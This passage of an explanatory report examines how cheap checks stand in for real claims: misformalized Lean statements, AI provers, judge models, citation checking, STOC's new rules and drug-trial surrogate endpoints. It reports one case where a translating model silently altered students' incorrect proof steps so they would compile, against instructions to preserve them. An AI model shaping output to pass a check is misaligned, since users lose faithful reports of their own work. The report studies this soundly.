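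| Source | The statement changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" became "equal to" |
| Source | Mathematical error | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

About 87% of the cases are translation errors. These are the easiest for a Lean expert from outside the field to fix, so the other two levels may be more common among errors nobody has found yet.

One real translation error produced an empty condition like the one in the invented example at the start of this report. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and wrote that the coefficient of *x*^*i* is odd for every natural number *i*. But above a polynomial's degree, all its coefficients are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so anything would have been true of "every polynomial with odd coefficients". The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

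Trying to formalize a problem sometimes shows that the informal version was unclear. Erdős problem 978 concerns a polynomial *f* of degree *k* with whole-number coefficients. It originally asked whether *f*(*n*) is "(*k* − 2)-power-free" for infinitely many *n*, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides *f*(*n*). If *k* is 3, no prime can divide *f*(*n*), so *f*(*n*) must be 1 or −1, which can happen only finitely often. If some prime to the power *k* − 2 divides every value of *f*, the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalize the problem, its informal version now requires that *k* is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and rules out such primes. A number theorist would probably have assumed most of these conditions when reading the original, but they have to be stated explicitly in a proof assistant.

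Erdős problem 728 concerns how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. In the formal version, the question was whether this gap could exceed any given multiple of log *n*, with *a* and *b* each larger than a fixed fraction of *n*. Setting *a* and *b* both equal to *n* solves this trivially. Both products are then *n*! *n*!, so one divides the other, and the gap is *n*, which is far larger than log *n*. The corrected version excludes this solution by also capping the gap at a multiple of log *n*.

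The vague wording of Erdős Problem #728 affected how mathematicians received an AI proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that on January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof from Aristotle, a theorem-proving system that had worked from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof was valid in Lean, but people still had to decide whether it answered the question. Participants in the problem's online forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and decided that the proof was only a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version they had settled on. It could, and Aristotle produced a second valid Lean proof on January 6.

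### Proof attempts as a test of the statement

An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture suggests that its formal statement is wrong. The *Formal Conjectures* maintainers therefore regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on the whole collection. It tries to both prove and disprove each statement, and people inspect whatever it finds. Most of these results reveal misformalizations.

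We should expect this when correct statements are hard to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 out of 100 open problems have a formal version that is accidentally easy. A prover that solves those 3 and only 2 of the other 97 has 5 accepted proofs, and 60% of them prove the wrong theorem. A stronger prover that solves the same 3 and 20 of the others has 23 accepted proofs, and 13% of them prove the wrong theorem. The maintainers therefore inspect the statement by hand whenever somebody proves an open conjecture.

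A proof of a flawed formal statement can still prove the intended theorem. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof worked for the intended problem too.

The collection also includes 2,144 small test statements, which check that definitions behave as they should. For example, a test that 1 + *x* has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition above. As with software tests, an author who misunderstands a concept can build that misunderstanding into the test.

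Another safeguard is to write the statement before anyone has a proof, so nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem in 2026, formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed both. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, also uses the collection's statement, with only technical changes.

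That doesn't settle which question people wanted answered. The official description of the Navier-Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Two are that the flow always stays smooth when no external force acts on the fluid. The other two, which OpenAI proved, are that the flow can break down under some suitably smooth force. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, mathematicians are still debating whether the proof answers the original question. It solves the official problem but doesn't show whether an unforced fluid can break down.

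### How often formal statements are wrong

In 2025, Ospanov and colleagues compared the formal and informal versions of the 488 problems in miniF2F by hand and found that more than half disagreed. Sixteen of the formal statements were impossible to prove. Another 88 were somewhat easier than the original problem, and 81 were so much easier that a competition judge would have given a proof little or no credit. Goedel-V2, the strongest of the five provers they tested, proved 73 of those 81 statements before the researchers restored the intended difficulty, but only 55 after.

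They also tested whole pipelines, in which one model translates the informal problem into Lean and another looks for a proof. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 189 of 244 test problems, but only 120 of those proofs matched the original competition problem closely enough to earn credit, a false-pass share of 37%. Human experts had already screened the translations against the benchmark's own wording, so much of the mismatch must have come from that wording. On a corrected version of the benchmark, Lean accepted 181 proofs and 170 matched, a false-pass share of 6%.

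Judge models greatly overstated how good the translations were when the translation model had many attempts per problem. Herald, a translation model, had a reported accuracy of 97% on miniF2F, as scored by a judge model. When Ospanov and colleagues gave Herald up to 128 attempts per problem, a judge accepted translations for 238 of the 244 test problems, but human experts accepted only 153. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, while the judge may have had many chances to accept one. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts, accepting 49.6% of the translations while they accepted 55.3%. The reversal is probably another effect of retrying until something passes.

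Expert-reviewed statements are better but not perfect. Every contribution to *Formal Conjectures* needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, but a later audit of 100 statements that were not open problems found at least 14 that didn't match their informal versions. Of these, 7 were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, 4 were impossible to prove, and 3 were weaker than intended. Only the last 3 could easily produce a false pass, so the overall rate of misformalizations can be several times the rate of dangerous misformalizations.

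Translation may be least reliable when the informal mathematics is wrong. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time, and tested it with 23 participants from a linear algebra course. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%).

In 12 cases, the system silently corrected the student's mistake. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean can't compile such a product, so the translating model revised its code until it compiled, even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning, including any mistakes. The compilation check made the translation less faithful because only a corrected version of the step could pass.

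### Testing a statement by its consequences

Lean can't compare a formal statement with an English sentence, so Mohammad and Sheikh compare what follows from each. A language model reads the English sentence and lists statements that should imply it or follow from it. Software translates these into Lean and searches for a proof of each expected implication for up to 30 seconds. If too many of the results are unexpected, the formal statement probably doesn't match the English sentence.

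One consequence of the extreme value theorem is that every continuous function on the numbers from 0 to 1 has an upper bound. This follows immediately from the faithful version, since the maximum is an upper bound. The swapped version does not help prove it.

The test has to check implications in both directions. If a translator drops an assumption and makes the formal statement too strong, it still implies everything the intended statement implies, so checking only for those consequences would miss the error. The test therefore also checks whether the formal statement follows from results that should be enough to prove it.

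To find useful consequences, the software introduces an error into the English sentence, for example by swapping its quantifiers or removing an assumption. It then prompts the language model for statements that follow from only one of the two versions.

The researchers tested this on Lean statements with deliberately added errors. The table shows how many altered statements each check caught while wrongly rejecting about 3% of the faithful ones (2% for compiling). The last two columns apply this report's earlier formula for a passed check, starting from an 80.6% chance that a statement is faithful, which was the rate for the study's translation model.

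| Check | Altered statements caught | A pass multiplies the odds by about | Chance of being faithful after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement compiles | 11.4% | 1.1 | 82% |
| Software can prove the statement | 41.2% | 1.6 | 87% |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% | 2.4 | 91% |
| A judge model compares the two versions | 63.3% | 2.6 | 92% |
| Test by consequences | 89.6% | 9.3 | 97% |

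The paper's abstract says compiling catches 41.2% of errors, but its results table shows that this figure is for finding a proof. Compiling catches far less. Finding a proof works best against missing assumptions, catching 62% of them compared with 46% of quantifier errors. The extreme value theorem example fits this pattern, since the version without "nonempty" was false and the swapped version was trivially true.

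The 97% is probably too optimistic for real translations, because the researchers made the errors by applying fixed rules, and the test checks for the same kinds of error. They also ran the test on 384 translations that a language model wrote and two experts labeled. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 between the test and the experts, 0.58 between a judge model and the experts, and 0.81 between the two experts. This is better evidence that the test outperforms a judge model, but it doesn't give a false-pass rate.

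The theory behind the test has a more serious problem. It counts a formal statement as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to a correct translation, but in ordinary logic any two proven theorems are equivalent, because each can be proved without assuming the other. Given enough time, Lean could prove the swapped version equivalent to the extreme value theorem by proving both. The test can distinguish them only because it stops after 30 seconds, so in practice it measures whether one statement follows *easily* from another. That is still useful, but the paper's mathematical guarantees don't cover it.

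One of the paper's examples shows what the test can miss. The English statement was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. In other words, a structure-preserving map between groups that sends only the identity to the identity never sends two different elements to the same place. The formal version replaced the group with a monoid, whose elements need not have inverses. The test accepted this version, and Mohammad and Sheikh attribute the acceptance to a mere difference of convention that doesn't change the consequences.

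But if the map starts from a monoid, the formal version is false. For example, the map that sends each pair of natural numbers to its sum sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Testing a well-chosen consequence would have exposed the error, but the language model apparently didn't come up with one.

The test also takes about 26 times as much computing as compiling the statement, or 8 times with a version that chooses its consequences more efficiently. A judge model takes twice as much. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the test to decide which statements experts should read first, not to replace the experts.

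### Verified software

A proof about a program has a further gap, because the program must run on a real computer. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that coordinate several computers over a network. Each came with a machine-checked proof that it worked as specified.

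The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. All of them were in parts of the system that the proofs assumed were correct or left out. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification. The researchers also searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. These rules are notoriously hard to get right, so the proofs had been effective there.

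Only the three specification bugs are misformalizations in the strict sense. The other assumptions matter just as much to a user, whose claim is that the system works with real networks and disks, which may not behave as the proof assumes. The specification can also be too weak, like the theorem about the zlib translation.

### The case against formal verification

Computer scientists were arguing about this long before AI could write proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, not just because somebody has written the proof down. They expected that proofs of program correctness would never earn the same confidence, because they are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They also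 pointed out that what people want from a program is informal, while the program is formal, so some step between the two must be informal.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, thought they had the wrong reason, since a proof can be valid whether or not anyone discusses it. He thought the real difficulty was that logic can establish facts about an abstract machine, but only experience can show how a physical one behaves. The bugs in the connecting code of the three verified systems support a moderate version of this argument, but they don't justify giving up on proofs, since the parts the proofs covered held up well.

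The main reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis is that people no longer need to read long proofs, because machines can check them. For a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, people would need to read only the statement and its definitions.

Even people who don't know Lean can do some of this reading. Guo and colleagues built a system that translates each formal step back into English and shows it to the student. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, but they agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps and 87% of the faithful ones. They were judging translations of their own reasoning, which is easier than judging somebody else's theorem.

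The reply makes the informal step much smaller but doesn't remove it, and the 14 faulty statements in the audit of 100 show that experts can get that step wrong. The social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described can concentrate on this smaller step. With Erdős problem 728, forum participants worked out what the question should be before they accepted the answer. Sothanaphan recounts that within weeks people had also simplified the Lean proof, rewritten it as ordinary mathematics and connected it to earlier work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who extended his own results in response. After AI systems solved two related Erdős problems, people noticed that modified versions of the same argument would solve both.

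The reply is weakest when the statement is long. The specification of an operating system can run to thousands of lines, and a theorem in a new area of mathematics may depend on a long chain of definitions that few people have used. A mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means, even if the theorem's last line looks correct.

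## Why does the easier question go unnoticed?

People often answer an easier question than the one they meant to answer, without noticing. Psychologists have studied this slip for decades, although one of their best-known demonstrations now looks doubtful. The slip is only part of the explanation, because someone who never makes it can still mistake a proxy for the claim.

### Attribute substitution

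Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, called the slip *attribute substitution*. Someone who has to judge one property of a thing instead judges a related property that comes to mind more easily. In his Nobel lecture the same year, Kahneman gave the example of estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. A person may answer according to how easily they can think of quick breakups.

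People answer an easier question in place of a hard one when the answer to the hard question doesn't come readily to mind, the answer to a related question does, and slower, more deliberate reasoning doesn't stop them from giving it. According to Kahneman, they understand the original question perfectly well but "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one". If they do notice, they correct the answer or drop it.

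Kahneman illustrates this with a survey of University of Illinois students, described in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987). The students rated their happiness with life in general from 1 to 11 and reported how many times a month they normally went on a date. Among the 60 students who rated their happiness first, the two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. Among the 60 who answered the dating question first, the correlation was 0.66. In Kahneman's interpretation, the dating question stirred up a feeling about that part of life, and the students reported that feeling as their happiness in general.

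Another 60 students also answered the dating question first, but the survey introduced the two questions together as two areas of life. Their answers to the two questions correlated at only 0.15, so these students kept the questions apart. Strack and colleagues think they were following the conversational rule that people shouldn't repeat what they have just said. Someone who answers "How is your wife?" and then "How is your family?" will probably talk about the children the second time.

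A large replication of a closely related study failed. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated a 1991 experiment by Schwarz, Strack and Mai that asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with life as a whole.

| Study | People | Correlation, general question first | Correlation, specific question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating and happiness, 1987 | 120 | −0.12 | 0.66 |
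| Relationship and life satisfaction, 1991 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Replication of the 1991 study, 2018 | 7,460 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

In the replication, the order of the questions had a tiny effect in the opposite direction. The replication didn't test the dating question itself, and its participants answered as part of a longer series of experiments, whereas nothing came before the two questions in 1991. But the psychology blog Replication Index, citing a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, says that earlier questions have only small and inconsistent effects on ratings of life satisfaction. The 0.66 is therefore weak evidence for attribute substitution.

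Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the idea more directly in an earlier experiment. Psychology graduate students read a description of Tom W., a fictitious student with a love of order and little sympathy for other people, and ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The researchers had written the description to fit the smaller fields, and they told the first group that it came from unreliable tests. The first group should therefore have relied mostly on the size of each field. Instead, their average ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking by resemblance.

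One objection is that people may take "likely" to mean "similar". Kahneman replies that educated people surely know the difference between probability and similarity, which seems right for graduate students in psychology. The 0.97 correlation compares group averages across only nine fields, so it doesn't show how many individuals judged similarity instead of probability. But averages that close would be surprising if only a few had.

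Citation checking seems to meet the conditions for attribute substitution. A reader may need several minutes to find out whether a page supports a sentence, but can see from the title whether the page is on the right topic. The two questions are similar enough that a yes to the second can feel like a yes to the first. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments asked anyone to check a source.

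### Measures mistaken for goals

Managers can make a similar mistake with performance measures. Suppose a hotel chain wants satisfied guests and tracks satisfaction with a survey. One manager hands out free drinks just before guests fill in the survey, knowing that this is a trick. Another comes to believe that raising the score is the job. Goodhart's law, that a measure used as a target becomes a worse measure, applies to both, but only the second manager has lost sight of the difference between the score and the guests' satisfaction. Accounting researchers call the second manager's mistake *surrogation*.

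Choi, Hecht and Tayler studied surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure of a firm's strategy as the strategy itself, in experiments where participants played managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure than when it depended on several. In a 2013 follow-up, participants who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to it.

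If these results carry over to software, a programmer who is told only to make the tests pass, and who had no say in what the program is for, is especially likely to forget that the tests are a proxy. A second measure may help partly by reminding people that neither is the goal.

### How citations affect trust

Readers trust an answer slightly more when it has citations, but they rarely look at the citations. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ten questions of their own on a website that returned short GPT-4 answers (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Some people saw answers with no citations, while others saw one or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed its web address when people moved the mouse over it. The links were the top Google results for the answer for some people, and were drawn at random from earlier participants'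 questions for others.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was too small to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that real citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.27 points less, so random citations still raised trust by about 0.13 points.

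According to the paper's abstract, citations significantly increased trust even when they were random, but there is little evidence for this. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations covers answers whose citations people had checked, and the difference was not significant (7.55 against 7.73).

The lower trust in random citations is also puzzling, because people looked at the addresses for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the rest, they saw only numbers, which looked the same in both groups. To account for the whole drop, the people who checked would have had to rate random citations nearly 3 points lower, but the answers they checked averaged only about 0.6 points below all cited answers. Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the drop. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave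 about ten, so all the results are less certain than they appear.

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but this may be because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. Finding a random link didn't noticeably reduce their trust in later answers.

Even the "valid" citations in this experiment were a proxy. Ding and colleagues searched for each answer after GPT-4 had written it and attached whatever Google returned. They didn't report whether those pages supported the answers. The participants' check was also very shallow, because a web address doesn't show what the page says.

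### What researchers check

Professional researchers check more, but often only whether a source exists. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 PhD students and 5 postdocs use AI tools such as ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity. Each participant spent half an hour on a task from their own research while thinking aloud, and learned only afterward that the study was about verification.

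One participant looked up a reference in Google Scholar to "verify the publication exists". Another was reassured when references appeared in a normal academic format. Several found sources whose title or description looked relevant but which didn't support what the AI had written. One of them said they could not have known this without looking at the paper.

A postdoc who had previously received false quotations searched a paper for one of ChatGPT's quotations and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The postdoc wrongly accepted the quotation as correct. This raised their confidence in the next two quotations, which they didn't check.

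Participants often checked a summary when it clashed with something they knew about the paper, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them. This is understandable, because readers don't suspect a mistake until it looks odd, but it leaves errors where readers are least able to recognize them. Some participants, however, said they took more care with unfamiliar topics.

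Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. One of the 16 participants noticed that the AI had named the wrong version of GPT-4 but let it go because the difference didn't matter for the task. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Nine said they didn't trust language models, so general distrust doesn't guarantee that people will check the right thing. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are.

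### Errors that survive the check

A proxy can mislead people even when they make no psychological mistake. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 citations are good, 60 are fabricated and 40 are unsupported. A perfect lookup removes the 60 fabrications, which cuts the share of bad citations from 10% to 4.3% (40 of 940). But the 40 errors that remain are all ones a lookup can't catch.

If the publisher runs the lookup before releasing the text, a reader who repeats it will find 940 real sources and no failures. The references will look exceptionally clean even if 400 of the 940 citations are unsupported. The same procedure had a false-pass rate of 40% for the publisher and has a rate of 100% for the reader.

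Similarly, AI systems in the study by Rao and colleagues used a tool to test their own links. The tool cut dead links to below 1%, so a reader who tests those links again will learn almost nothing.

Experience doesn't easily correct the reader's confidence. Anyone who clicks on a dead link notices the problem, but people notice an unsupported citation only if they read the source. They therefore remember the fabrications that the lookup caught and rarely hear about the errors it missed.

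### "Verified" without saying what

People also repeat the word "verified" without saying what was verified. Suppose a research assistant opens all forty links in a report and writes "links verified". The project manager tells the client that the citations are verified, and the client tells the board that the findings are verified. The manager and the client each changed only one noun, and neither meant to mislead anyone, but the board now relies on a claim that nobody has checked.

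The name SWE-bench Verified is easy to misunderstand in this way. Engineers reviewed the tasks, but someone who hears that a model solved most of them could easily think engineers also verified the model's fixes. Similarly, "verified in Lean" is true of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes code, but a reader may think it also applies to the accompanying paper, whose argument the code doesn't match.

Labels can mislead even wary people. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, one participant was using Consensus, a search tool for research papers, which wrongly labeled a paper a systematic review. The participant distrusted the tool's chatbot, which had described the paper as a "study", but believed the label and discarded the paper because they didn't want systematic reviews.

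### When the producers change

A bridging assumption can hold for years and then fail because different people, or machines, start producing the work. One example is the link Terence Tao described between good writing and good mathematics.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of authors who understood their work used to submit polished papers, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Polish then multiplied the odds that an author understood the paper by 9. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 90%, that factor falls to less than 1.1. A referee who reads as carefully as before now learns almost nothing from polish about whether the author understood the paper. The referee can't detect this change from the prose, because a polished paper looks the same as it did before.

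The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its 2027 rules in response to this problem. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now make it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why people study it. STOC wants speakers to be able to explain their results and answer questions about them. It also expected submissions to rise from about 800 to between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules.

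STOC now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the paper. Its *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible and no AI-generated presenter. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The conference also tells reviewers who the authors are, makes submissions public and limits each author to five papers.

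The video is a new proxy for understanding. It shows that an author can talk through the paper, and the bridging assumption is that someone who can do so understands it. Authors may use AI to prepare slides and organize the talk, so a determined author could rehearse a script. A recording also can't show whether the author could answer the basic questions STOC worries about. Still, giving a clear 20-minute technical talk takes far more effort than asking a model for a paper, and a very poor talk is good evidence that the speaker doesn't understand the work.

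An author's understanding also doesn't show whether the theorem is true. Authors can understand a flawed proof or submit a correct one that they can't explain. STOC's *Call for Papers* keeps the written paper as the main object of review and requires it to contain proofs that let readers fully verify the main claims. STOC describes the new rules as experiments and plans to find out which ones work.

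### Institutions and automated checkers

The experiments on attribute substitution studied individuals, so they don't directly explain what institutions do. When a journal looks up every reference, somebody has usually chosen that procedure knowing what it tests. The confusion may come later, when an editor who didn't choose the procedure sees "references checked" on a form. The closest evidence about that editor comes from the surrogation experiments, which studied people working toward measures within a firm, but they don't show how often real organizations make the mistake.

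Institutions can also notice when a bridging assumption has failed. The 99 members of STOC's program committee debated the effects of AI at length and voted on the new rules. A single referee reviewing a pile of papers would have had less reason to ask whether polish was still a sign of quality.

A link tester can't swap a hard question for an easy one, because its programmer gave it only one question. Judge models are a less clear case because they sometimes accept a source that only shares a topic with the sentence citing it, which looks like attribute substitution. But similar mistakes can have different causes, and Kahneman's explanation depends on what comes easily to a person's mind, so it may not apply to models.

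Researchers could test the resemblance with the design of the Tom W. experiment. A judge model would rank a set of citations by how well each source matches the sentence's topic and, in separate runs, by how well it supports the sentence. The set would need many sources that are on topic but don't support the sentence. If the two rankings were nearly the same, the judge would in effect be answering the topic question both times. In the study by Onweller and colleagues, any such substitution seems to have been only partial, because the judge scored some models high on topic and low on factual support.

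## When can a cheap check reasonably stand in for the claim?

A cheap check can stand in for a claim if someone has compared its results with the claim itself on the same kind of work, and if nobody has since been selecting work for passing the check. Medical researchers have studied this question for decades because drug trials often measure a proxy for what patients care about. Some of these proxies have held up well, but one led doctors to prescribe drugs that raised the death rate.

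### Surrogate endpoints

Patients want to know whether a drug will help them live longer, feel better or function better. A trial outcome that measures one of these directly is a *clinical endpoint*. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, explain that clinical endpoints can be expensive or difficult to measure, take years to occur, or be so rare that a trial needs a huge number of patients. Researchers therefore often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, which they expect to predict the clinical one. For example, they may measure blood pressure in place of heart attacks, or tumor shrinkage in place of survival.

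The claim here is that the drug helps patients, and the proxy is that it improves the surrogate. The bridging assumption is that drugs that improve the surrogate also help patients.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the rate of death from cardiac complications. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed them, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs, and doctors expected them to save lives.

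The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. It began enrolling patients at 27 centers in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Only those patients entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already met the proxy, suppression of extra beats, so the trial directly tested the bridging assumption.

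In April 1989 the investigators stopped using encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) gives the deaths by cause, and Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the size of each group.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
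| Noncardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients over an average of ten months. Most of these deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators continued the trial with moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

Doctors would have had trouble noticing the higher death rate in their own practices. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina and other nonfatal problems. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them. The doctor would also see the extra beats disappear in patients taking the drugs.

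The link between extra beats and death was real, but it came from comparing people with more extra beats to people with fewer, not people who took a drug to people who didn't. A badly damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the damage in place. In 1991 the investigators still didn't know how the drugs had killed people. Molenberghs and colleagues conclude that a correlation between the surrogate and the clinical endpoint isn't enough, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the clinical endpoint.

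The same mistake is possible with citations. Sentences with working links may be right more often than sentences with dead ones, because a system that invents links probably makes other errors too. But if a tool makes the system replace its dead links, more of the links will work while the sentences may be no more accurate.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate deserves the name only if a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. Suppose the true endpoint is death. Let *x* be the treatment, *S*(*t*) the history of the surrogate up to time *t*, and *λ* the death rate at time *t* among patients who are still alive. Prentice's two working criteria are:

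- *λ*(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = *λ*(*t*; *S*(*t*)). For patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate is the same whichever treatment they received.
- *λ*(*t*; *S*(*t*)) ≠ *λ*(*t*). The surrogate history does help to predict death.

If the first criterion holds, a treatment can change the death rate only by changing the surrogate, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change the death rate. To infer a change in the death rate from a change in the surrogate, researchers also need the second criterion, and they must assume that the treatment's good and bad effects on the surrogate don't exactly cancel out.

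Molenberghs and colleagues present Prentice's approach as four criteria. In their simplest version, *Z* is 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo, *S* and *T* are measurements of the surrogate and the true endpoint, and each equation includes random variation.

| Criterion | Equation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | *S* = *a*₁ + *αZ* | *α* ≠ 0 |
| The treatment affects the true endpoint | *T* = *a*₂ + *βZ* | *β* ≠ 0 |
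| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | *T* = *a*₃ + *γS* | *γ* ≠ 0 |
| The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect | *T* = *a*₄ + *δZ* + *ηS* | *δ* = 0 |

The last criterion matters most. In an invented example, extra heartbeats stop in 20% of patients on a placebo and 80% of patients on either of two drugs. Drug A affects survival only by stopping the extra beats, while drug B also adds 8 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

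| Treatment | Deaths if beats stop | Deaths if beats continue | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Drug A | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| Drug B | 13% | 23% | 15% |

In all three rows, patients whose abnormal beats stop are less likely to die, so the surrogate looks like a good predictor whichever drug a researcher studies. But drug B raises the death rate from 13% to 15%. The surrogate fails the last criterion for drug B because, among patients with the same surrogate result, those who took the drug are more likely to die.

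One objection is that hardly any surrogate can meet this standard, since a surrogate fails if the treatment affects survival in any way that bypasses it. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" too, and mentioned a large trial in which a prevention program improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but apparently did not reduce deaths from heart disease as expected. He also stressed that a surrogate works only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs. Smoking habits might show whether an education program will prevent lung cancer but would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent it.

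The last criterion is also hard to test. Researchers usually check whether *δ* differs significantly from zero, but a small trial may fail to detect a real difference. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin instead proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, (*β* − *δ*)/*β*. For drug A, *β* is −6 percentage points and *δ* is 0, which gives 100%. For drug B, *β* is +2 and *δ* is +8, which gives −300%, although a true proportion can't be negative. Molenberghs and colleagues warn that the measure is unstable when the overall effect is close to zero, and that its confidence intervals tend to be very wide.

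### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial shows only one effect on the surrogate and one on the true endpoint, so it can't establish how well one predicts the other. Statisticians now prefer to collect many trials. For each trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *αᵢ*, and its effect on the true endpoint, *βᵢ*. In the simplest version, they then calculate:

*R*² = cov(*α*, *β*)² / (var(*α*) × var(*β*))

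*R*² is the share of the variation in *βᵢ*, the effect on the true endpoint, that *αᵢ*, the effect on the surrogate, accounts for. If *R*² is 1, *αᵢ* predicts *βᵢ* exactly, and if *R*² is 0, *αᵢ* is no help in predicting *βᵢ*. A surrogate can predict very well which patients will die and still have an *R*² near 0 if the drugs that improve it most are no better than others at keeping people alive.

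This standard is less strict than Prentice's. Drugs can affect survival in ways that bypass the surrogate, provided those effects are similar from trial to trial. Trials that found no significant benefit still count as evidence. But the standard requires many trials. Molenberghs and colleagues had only five trials of schizophrenia drugs, and they caution that a line fitted to five points can make a surrogate look better than it is.

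One disappointing trial is also weak evidence against a surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) simulated cancer-screening trials in which the number of advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for deaths. The trials detected an effect on advanced cancers 76% of the time but an effect on deaths only 37% of the time, because deaths are rarer. Many trials would therefore appear to contradict a valid surrogate.

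### A surrogate that has held up

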